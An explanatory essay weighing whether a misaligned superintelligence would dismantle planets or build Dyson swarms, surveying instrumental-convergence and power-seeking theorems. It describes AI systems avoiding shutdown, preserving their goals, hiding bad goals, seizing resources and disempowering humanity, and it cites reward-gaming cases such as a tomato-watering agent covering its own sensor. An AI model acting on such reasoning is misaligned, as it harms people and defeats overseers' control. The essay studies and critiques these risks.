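# Astronomical construction by a superintelligent AI and what it would mean for human survival

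## The claim and the ideas behind it

Astronomical construction is engineering that uses the matter or energy of planets, stars or galaxies. Examples include taking Mercury apart for its metal and surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and engineering. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that a superintelligence would build on this scale, and that humans would die as a side effect. In their account, the AI would put the materials and energy that keep people alive to another use, without any malice toward them.

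Neither people nor any existing AI can do any of this. The heaviest object people have assembled in space, the International Space Station, weighs about 420 tonnes. The best-known proposal for building around the Sun would use a mass equal to Jupiter's, which is more than 10^21 times greater. The subject is therefore speculative throughout, though some parts are better supported than others. Known physics is enough to work out a good deal about what a builder could do and what would happen to Earth. Claims about what an AI would want rest mostly on judgement, with a little support from proofs about idealised agents and experiments on present systems.

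### The argument in four steps

The argument takes for granted that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended (this is what "misaligned" means), and that people cannot stop it. Four further things then have to be true:

1. The AI wants far more energy and matter than it could get from Earth's present economy. An AI with modest goals might not, and nor might one for which extra resources soon stop being useful.
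2. It can build on an astronomical scale. Physics might forbid this, or make it so slow that nobody now alive need worry.
3. The building makes Earth uninhabitable. If the AI works far away, or leaves Earth its sunlight and keeps its heat off the planet, people could survive next to an enormous construction site.
4. Nothing restrains the AI. Even slight care for humans might be enough to make it spare them, as might the prospect of trade, or reluctance to take steps that it could never undo.

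All four steps have to hold, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, given the earlier ones, should give the whole chain about 66%. At 50% per step, the chain has about a 6% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone can find every step fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The chain is a special case of a broader worry. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the arguments for catastrophic risk. They ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. None of their answers depends on an AI dismantling a planet. An AI might disempower humans just to stop them interfering, and a takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, could kill people by ordinary means. A sound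 objection to the second or third step above would therefore rule out one way a misaligned superintelligence could kill people, but it would not show that such a system was safe.

Opinions on the broader worry vary widely. Bales and colleagues cite a small group of pessimists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treat extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI. They also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and David Thorstad, who doubts that the risk is even that large. Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, rather than to prove it or show that it is very likely. That seems the right way to read the narrower argument too.

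### What it means for an AI to want something

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with its final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns. People have no drive to fill them in, but they do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with other things they care about. He argues that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The first step relies mainly on this claim, which is called instrumental convergence.

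"Wants" is shorthand here. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument requires only systems that pursue goals in some sense and are very capable at tasks useful for gaining power. The systems don't need to be conscious or have humanlike desires. Carlsmith argues that goal-pursuing systems are so useful for complicated work that developers will build them on purpose, or training will produce them unintentionally. But the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

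Small, harmless cases of misalignment have already occurred. Developers trained one system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. That reward was flawed, but training can also fail with a sound one. Rohin Shah and co-workers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped, but it kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Bales and colleagues use both cases to show why developers may fail to foresee what a much more capable system will do.

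Many versions of the argument also assume that the AI maximises expected utility. To work out the expected utility of an action *a*, take each possible outcome *o*, multiply its value to the agent by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose an AI values only paperclips, and each one is worth one unit of utility. A cautious plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. A bold plan has a 1% chance of yielding a million, and otherwise yields none. The cautious plan has an expected utility of 1,000 and the bold one 10,000, so the AI takes the bold plan even though it will almost certainly fail. An agent like this accepts a small chance of success when the payoff is large enough, and the resources in space make very large payoffs possible.

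The usual reason for expecting an AI to behave that way comes from a family of "coherence arguments". According to these arguments, an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser can be manipulated into leaving itself worse off by its own standards, and a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid this. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both replied that avoiding manipulation is less closely tied to maximising expected utility than the simple versions of the arguments imply. Expected utility is best treated as a convenient model of an AI's choices, and some conclusions will depend on that model.

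### Whether intelligence would correct a foolish goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This is a response to the objection that an AI clever enough to take a planet apart would also see that paperclips aren't worth it. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. More intelligence would make the AI better at counting sand, but it would not obviously make it lose interest in doing so.

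The defence depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence": skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning more facts will not by itself give a sand-counting AI new aims. But Bostrom's argument does not require Hume to be right. He allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, and observes that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed for such understanding. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly for the other six days of the week.

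Bostrom adds some limits to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible. It doesn't establish how likely developers are to end up with a sand-counter, or that they could install a goal of their choosing.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object on different grounds. They accept that orthogonality might hold for intelligence in the planning sense, but argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They argue that a system with this ability would seek rational and ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this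 way. Bostrom (2003) gives a second answer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goals it has now, and by that standard, adopting a different one usually looks like a loss. He restricts the point to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and grants that humans may not have one. Reflection might therefore be more likely to change the goals of an AI whose motives were as muddled as ours.

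Ben Goertzel's objection is probably the strongest. An AI's goals won't be drawn at random from all possible goals, because human intentions, training methods and technical limits will shape them. What matters is how AIs with the resulting goals behave, and the orthogonality thesis could be true and tell us little about that. The thesis does rule out assuming that great intelligence brings good values, and the argument relies on it only for that point.

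### Where the scenario came from

The idea of astronomical construction is older than the idea that an AI would carry it out. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a new way to look for extraterrestrial civilisations. He reasoned that a civilisation whose population and energy needs kept growing would eventually capture most of its star's light, and that its structures, at roughly 200 to 300 kelvin, would glow in the infrared with the power of a star. *Making Habitable Worlds* (Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram, 2023) traces the idea to J. D. Bernal's space habitats of 1929 and Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, which Dyson acknowledged as an inspiration. Dyson imagined the mass of Jupiter spread into a shell two to three metres thick. He later clarified that a solid shell is mechanically impossible and that he had meant a swarm of objects on independent orbits, now usually called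 a Dyson swarm.

Dyson assumed that population growth would motivate the builders, which he conceded was "anthropomorphic". In the AI versions of the story, the motive is instead a goal that more resources would help the AI achieve.

The first of these is attributed to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but only in secondhand accounts. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with suggesting that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls a similar remark from a conversation around 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. In that version, the machine is trying to play perfect chess and might take over the resources of the universe. In *Riemann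 Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI-safety site Alignment Forum, the machine converts the solar system and kills humanity in the process. That entry credits the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

In every version, the lesson is that a purely intellectual task can have seizing matter and power as a subgoal, even if the task includes no mention of either. As Drexler remembers it, Minsky gave a more everyday example alongside the chess machine: for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

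In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first uses a paperclip maximiser to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, since a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he uses it to show the harm a design error could do. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in the goal system, and the AI turns first all of Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He did not offer this as a forecast, and has since said he doesn't expect it to happen as described. Still, he concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk.

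Yudkowsky used the same example at about the same time, but to make a somewhat different point. According to *Paperclip Maximizer*, another Alignment Forum entry, he has since explained that nobody in his story asks for paperclips. People give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The entry now uses tiny "molecular squiggles" in place of paperclips, to discourage the common reading in which a factory owner words an order badly. That reading does fit Bostrom's text, which attributes the problem to the design of the goal system. The boat that circled for points is a small real example of Bostrom's version, and the useless shields are closer to Yudkowsky's.

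The most quoted line also comes from Yudkowsky. In a 2008 book chapter, he wrote that an AI need neither love you nor hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He meant that an AI could kill people out of indifference. The remark is weak if taken literally, because human bodies would add almost nothing to an AI's supply of raw material. All living humans together weigh roughly 4 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass. The remark is much stronger when applied to the ground, air and sunlight that people depend on.

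The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to this sort of future, in which the universe's "dumb" matter is transformed into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this passage with the worry about AI alignment. The physical process is much the same as in Minsky's story, but the two accounts differ over whose purposes it serves and what happens to the people who were there before.

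### The scale of the energy involved

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 20 trillion times the roughly 1.85 × 10^13 watts that humanity used in 2019. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but even that is more than 9,000 times what people use.

Writers on this subject often express such quantities on the Kardashev scale. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed sorting civilisations into three types by the power they can use. Type I has roughly a planet's worth, Type II the output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. He set Type I near humanity's consumption at the time, about 4 × 10^12 watts. Carl Sagan later raised it to 10^16 watts and added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. On Sagan's version, each type has ten billion times the power of the one below it.

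| | Power (watts) | Sagan's K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World energy use, 2019 | 1.85 × 10^13 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.12 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's figure for a galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 |

The scale is logarithmic, so small steps on it represent large increases in energy use. Going from 0.73 to 2.06 would take about 44 doublings of humanity's 2019 energy use.

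## Why many different goals would favour more energy and matter

Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for this in 2008, when he described the "basic AI drives". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) restates it using a paperclip maximiser. Such a system has a strong incentive to stay in working order, because it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if someone destroyed the system. It has an incentive to keep its present goal for the same reason, and to gather resources because every paperclip takes metal and energy. The reasoning applies equally to an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand.

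Bostrom's 2012 paper developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five goals that many agents would share: staying in existence, keeping their final goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The last matters most for astronomical construction. An agent can turn matter into computers, space probes or defences, which serve many purposes and need energy to run. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom wrote that an AI that only wants to calculate pi would, in many situations, have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources". Pi has infinitely many digits, so this AI can always use another computer. An AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might not have the same reason to keep acquiring resources.

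Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that someone could expect a superintelligent AI to gather resources without being able to foresee its plans. They are answering the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, and they use the example of a strong chess program. You can't predict its next move, because you don't play as well as it does, but you can predict that it will beat you. *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference entry, suggests calling a strategy convergent if, intuitively, at least 90% of possible utility functions would favour a plan that includes it. Its example is moving matter and energy efficiently, perhaps with superconducting cables. The 90% is a threshold for intuitive judgement, and nobody has counted the utility functions.

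In his definition, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Gallow points out that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up and what else it could be doing. Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

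### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to replace the informal argument with a proof. Their model has three parts:

1. The universe consists of a number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent takes one action in each region. The region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.
2. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones.
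3. The agent gives each region a utility that depends on the region's state, and adds these up. It chooses the feasible strategy that leads to the highest total at the end:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter. This also covers space travel, since the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

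An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever state the region is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point produces something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it.

The proof starts with any strategy that takes nothing from a region the agent doesn't care about. Adding a cheap lunch in that region, using only resources the strategy had left idle, produces a new strategy that is just as good, because the agent can still do everything it was going to do elsewhere. If the extra resources would let it achieve more somewhere else, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

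Suppose that stripping a region uses 2 units of resources and yields 5, and that each unit produces one unit of utility elsewhere. The net gain is 3, so an agent benefits from stripping the region only if it values the intact region at less than 3. An indifferent agent gains the full 3, and an agent that values the intact region at 2 still gains 1, so both strip it. An agent that values it at 4 would end up 1 worse off, so it leaves the region alone.

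*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out the theorem for agents with some concern for the region. If the region's state can make a difference of at most *c* to the agent, and the extra resources are worth more than *c* elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The theorem does not prove the converse, that an agent with more concern will spare the region. The agent in the example spares it only because it must either strip the whole region, destroying all its value, or take nothing. An agent that could take part of a region while losing little of what it cares about might well do so.

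Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the same trade-off with a toy "Bit Universe", which is divided into regions of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a disordered bit, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values 1s more in some regions than in others. Suppose a 1 is worth three points in region A and one point in region B. Disordering a 1 in B and using the energy to make a 1 in A loses one point and gains three, so the agent continues until there are no 1s left in B or no 0s left in A.

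If humans live in one of the regions, an agent that gives that region a low weight burns everything there. An agent that gives it a high weight still rearranges it to suit its own measure, and the people who live there probably want something more complicated than a large number of 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a region is not necessarily safe because an AI cares about its state. The AI would have to care about it in roughly the way its inhabitants do.

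Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about and which he grinds up every morning. He also notes that the weight on the human region comes from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers. If they make it large, the same mathematics implies that the agent will move resources into the human region. He suggests simple safeguards, such as multiplying the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it morally non-catastrophic. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the theorems as a prediction. But his safeguards assume that developers can give an AI the goals they choose, while the argument about a misaligned superintelligence assumes they failed to.

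The model also bears on two reasons for optimism. Some writers expect powerful AIs to behave well because cooperation and trade are useful too. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than taking the resources would. Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. In the model, however, abundance elsewhere does not protect a region as long as the agent has a use for one more unit of resources. The region is safe only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent cares enough about it to forgo the gain. Earth's value to a builder depends on physics and economics.

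The proofs are elementary, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online commentary, describes the result as a proof within a "reasonable toy model", and its writer became slightly more worried about unfriendly AI after reading the paper. A slight increase in worry seems about right. The least realistic assumption is probably that regions are independent, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. Earth depends on sunlight from outside the region where people live, so a builder could harm Earth without touching that region.

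### Counting possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues asked in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021) how many of an agent's possible goals would lead it to keep its options open. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents a simplified version of their model before criticising it.

The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as a measure of how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

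Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power concerns future reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues avoid assuming that some goals are likelier than others by considering every way of assigning a set of rewards to the states. For example, a very patient agent might be able to either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of two other states. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. The shutdown state gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. If staying on led to nine possible final states instead of two, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of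 the assignments.

The theorems generalise this. If the futures open to an agent from one state include a copy of those open from another, at least as many shufflings give the first state more power than the second as give it less. An action that leads to the larger set of futures is also optimal at least as often as one that leads to the smaller set, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route. Models often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

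None of this is specifically about energy or matter. Turner and colleagues do conjecture, without proof, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Energy and matter would probably give a physical agent more possible futures, but that is an extra assumption. Power in their sense is also just the ability to achieve one's own goals, which Thorstad notes would be useful even to an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales.

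Thorstad objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering Dreamland. If that means agents would tend to go there, there is an easy way to neutralise dangerous AIs. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this gives up the idea that counting states predicts behaviour, which the conclusion about shutdown depended on.

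This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it does not affect Omohundro's original one. A paperclip maximiser avoids being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips. It would avoid Dreamland for the same reason, however many states Dreamland had, since it would make fewer paperclips if it spent forever counting sheep.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most shufflings of its values would make it stay on. Those shufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but one he was never likely to become. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive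 for trained agents*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, extends the theorems. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to such extensions too.

### When one position offers more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to capture what is right about the idea without assuming separate regions or a stream of rewards. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a "lottery", meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

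Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random in a weak sense, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals of any size is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He doubts the argument that training would eliminate agents that don't maximise expected utility, but he assumes expected utility maximisation because it is standard in the field. He then compares four ways to define when one position gives more power than another.

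| Relation | What it requires | What a random agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | The position offers every lottery that the other one does, and more | Chooses it more often than the other |
| Interiority | The position extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some outcomes swap labels | Chooses it at least as often as the other |
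| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some outcomes swap labels | Chooses it more often than the other |

Survival usually fits the first two relations, because a dead agent has only one lottery available and a living agent could probably get the same one by doing nothing. Energy, money and computing power fit interiority if they raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it might want, though Tarsney admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". Where interiority holds, the agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the stronger position, so the result covers some cases in which gaining power is risky.

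Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so it's possible that none of the four relations applies. Tarsney proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

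- An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. It expects 1 from position A and 5/6 from position B, so it prefers A.
- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. It expects 1/3 from position A and 1/2 from position B, so it prefers B.

Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which sort of agent is more common. Predicting an AI's behaviour in such cases would require information about how it acquired its goals.

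The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position has a higher expected utility. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities of outcomes. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of gaining such power. Even these AIs may not seek it if they would have to sacrifice a great deal or if their prospects are already very good. Convergence may be relatively little help in predicting behaviour in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope to come close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

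The argument about astronomical construction assumes a superintelligence that people cannot stop, which is close to the case where Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative. But an agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Matter and energy are harder to share, since an atom in a solar collector can't also be part of a forest. Conflict is therefore more likely over resources than over power in Tarsney's sense, but only if the AI wants the particular resources that people depend on.

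### What random desires favour

Gallow also gives an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, random desires, and finds much less convergence. He assumes that, before we know what Sia wants, we should expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well, and that she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount. He also assumes that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

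On these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act X to act Y as Y to X, for any two acts in a one-off decision, including taking the planet apart and leaving it alone. With three or more acts, she can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow shows that if there are *n* acts, and Sia may care about which one she performs, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. That minimum is 25% with three acts but less than 0.1% with twelve, so the guarantee is weak when she has many options.

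He does find three biases. Sia somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance if her desires follow a normal distribution. In many simple cases, she is more likely than not to keep her present desires. She also favours choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and how much she likes each prize is drawn independently from the same distribution. Today's prize has only a 10% chance of being the one she likes best, so she waits 90% of the time.

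None of the three biases favours resources as such, or even survival. Sia might play Russian roulette if surviving it led to further choices and the safe option led to none. The biases could also count against technology if it made the future less predictable. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow finds preserving final goals the most plausible of the five goals on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

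One reason to think that Gallow's result understates the case for resources is that comparing plans in pairs can hide a strong pattern. If 90 out of 100 plans begin by gathering energy, and each plan is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, then any two plans are evenly matched, but there is a 90% chance that her favourite begins with energy. She waits for a better prize for the same reason. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, one reader argued that most random agents would want control early so that they could use it later. Gallow replied that a larger number of plans would favour the early step, but that such plans might also leave more to chance, and he had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

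The second reason is that Sia's desires are stranger than a paperclip maximiser's. How much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another that differs only in a tiny detail, such as which button she pressed to get there. An agent that wants paperclips values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, and would find more metal useful in nearly all of them. Gallow defends his approach by arguing that real agents can care about their own actions, so an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to collect atoms. That is possible, but his result assumes we know almost nothing about an AI's goals, and training gives developers at least some information about them.

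### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

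He uses money to show how much they differ. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he does pursue it, in that he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and most wouldn't want it even if they expected to succeed. To be a threat, an AI would have to want power or resources and also accept the ruin of humanity as a consequence of getting them.

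The usual informal defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned AIs, with goals the developers didn't intend, and that these AIs will seek disastrous amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. For the defence to work, an AI must either give far too little weight to human disempowerment or value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that disempowerment.

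He accepts that training goes wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He also accepts that bad goals can be hard to detect, particularly if an AI has a reason to hide them. But he denies that such cases show training will go wrong badly enough. Many of them involve very simple systems, and he expects more capable ones, trained on a broader range of situations, to misunderstand less.

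As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that an AI need not take instructions absurdly literally. But the answer is weak evidence about what a system would do, since a model can describe good conduct without reliably following it, and an AI with bad goals would also have reason to give the right answer.

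Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which doesn't show that it is false. He is right that it needs its own argument. But his definition refers to a "wide range of agents", which is a demanding standard. If developers built only one unstoppable superintelligence, only that system's goals would matter, and it could be dangerous even if most possible AIs were not. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

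### Whether training selects for tenacity

One reply to Gallow and Thorstad does not depend on random goals. Developers want AIs that can finish difficult work, so they train them on difficult tasks and reinforce whatever leads to success. The systems that succeed tend to try another route when the first is blocked, obtain the tools they lack and not give up early. After enough training on enough kinds of task, an AI might acquire a general habit of getting past obstacles. That habit would include looking for more resources when it runs short, even if nobody intended it.

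If this reply is right, Gallow's assumption of random desires leaves out the most important influence on what an AI would want. The reply also weakens Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing. His parents presumably didn't select him for success at any task regardless of method, while training that measures only results comes closer to this. The reply makes Goal Pursuit considerably more plausible for AIs trained to do long and difficult work.

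This argument gives less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent can try very hard without crossing moral lines, as a tenacious surgeon can without stealing organs. Developers can penalise an AI for breaking rules as well as reward it for finishing, and training would then select for persistence within limits. But a tenacious system may see those limits as obstacles. If developers penalise only the violations they notice, they may also select for violations they don't notice.

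So the disagreement is largely about which habit training strengthens more, and whether that habit would persist in a system far more capable than its trainers. Experiments on present AI systems provide some evidence on the first question. Both optimists and pessimists have to extrapolate on the second, because no training task offers an AI a real chance to dismantle a planet.

### Which steps are proved

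The best-supported step is that more energy and matter would be useful to agents with many different goals. In the regions model, an indifferent agent provably takes resources when they bring it a net benefit. Tarsney proves that random agents tend to prefer positions with more power, in cases where his relations can rank the positions. Applying these results to real energy and matter also requires assuming that these resources would be of some use for most goals, which is a fairly safe judgement about the physical world.

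The claim that an AI would pursue resources because they are useful has been proved only within models that specify the agent's goals and what it must give up for each action. Whether a real AI would pursue them depends on how training shapes its goals and how easily it could get the resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similarly conditional claim, that resources could acquire instrumental value depending on the system and the constraints on it.

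It is a further assumption that an agent would pursue more energy and matter regardless of the harm to humans. In the example of the region that yields 5 units for 2, the agent would leave the region intact if it valued doing so at more than the net gain of 3. The theorems take that value as given. Misalignment is a reason to fear that a superintelligence would put a low value on human survival, and tenacity is a reason to fear that it would push past whatever limits it had learned, but neither determines how low the value would be. The theorems also don't establish the size of the net gain in reality, which depends on how much a builder would gain by using Earth when it already had the rest of the solar system.

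## Whether a limited goal would stop the building

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI that wants exactly one million might also build without end. A small factory could make that many in a few days, but the AI could not be completely sure that it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, or its memories of making them might be false. More computers and better instruments would make it slightly surer, so it would always have a reason to build them.

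Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on his book, applies the same argument to a goal of making just ten paperclips.

### The search for certainty

Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. When it finishes the millionth paperclip, it puts the chance of an error at 0.001. Each further check finds and repairs nine-tenths of the errors that might remain, so the chance of error falls tenfold. After *n* checks, the expected utility is:

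EU(*n*) = 1 − 10^−(3 + *n*)

The *n*th check adds 9 × 10^−(3 + *n*), which shrinks quickly but is never zero. If using resources has no downside for the AI, one more check is always better than stopping.

A small cost changes this. Suppose each check uses resources that the AI values at 0.000001, a millionth of the value of success.

| Checks | Chance of error | Gain from the latest check | Expected utility if checks are free | Expected utility after costs |
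| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.999899 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.99999 | 0.999988 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.999999 | 0.999996 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999959 |

The AI stops after three checks because a fourth would use slightly more resources than it is worth. If each check used a thousandth of the resources, the AI would run only three more.

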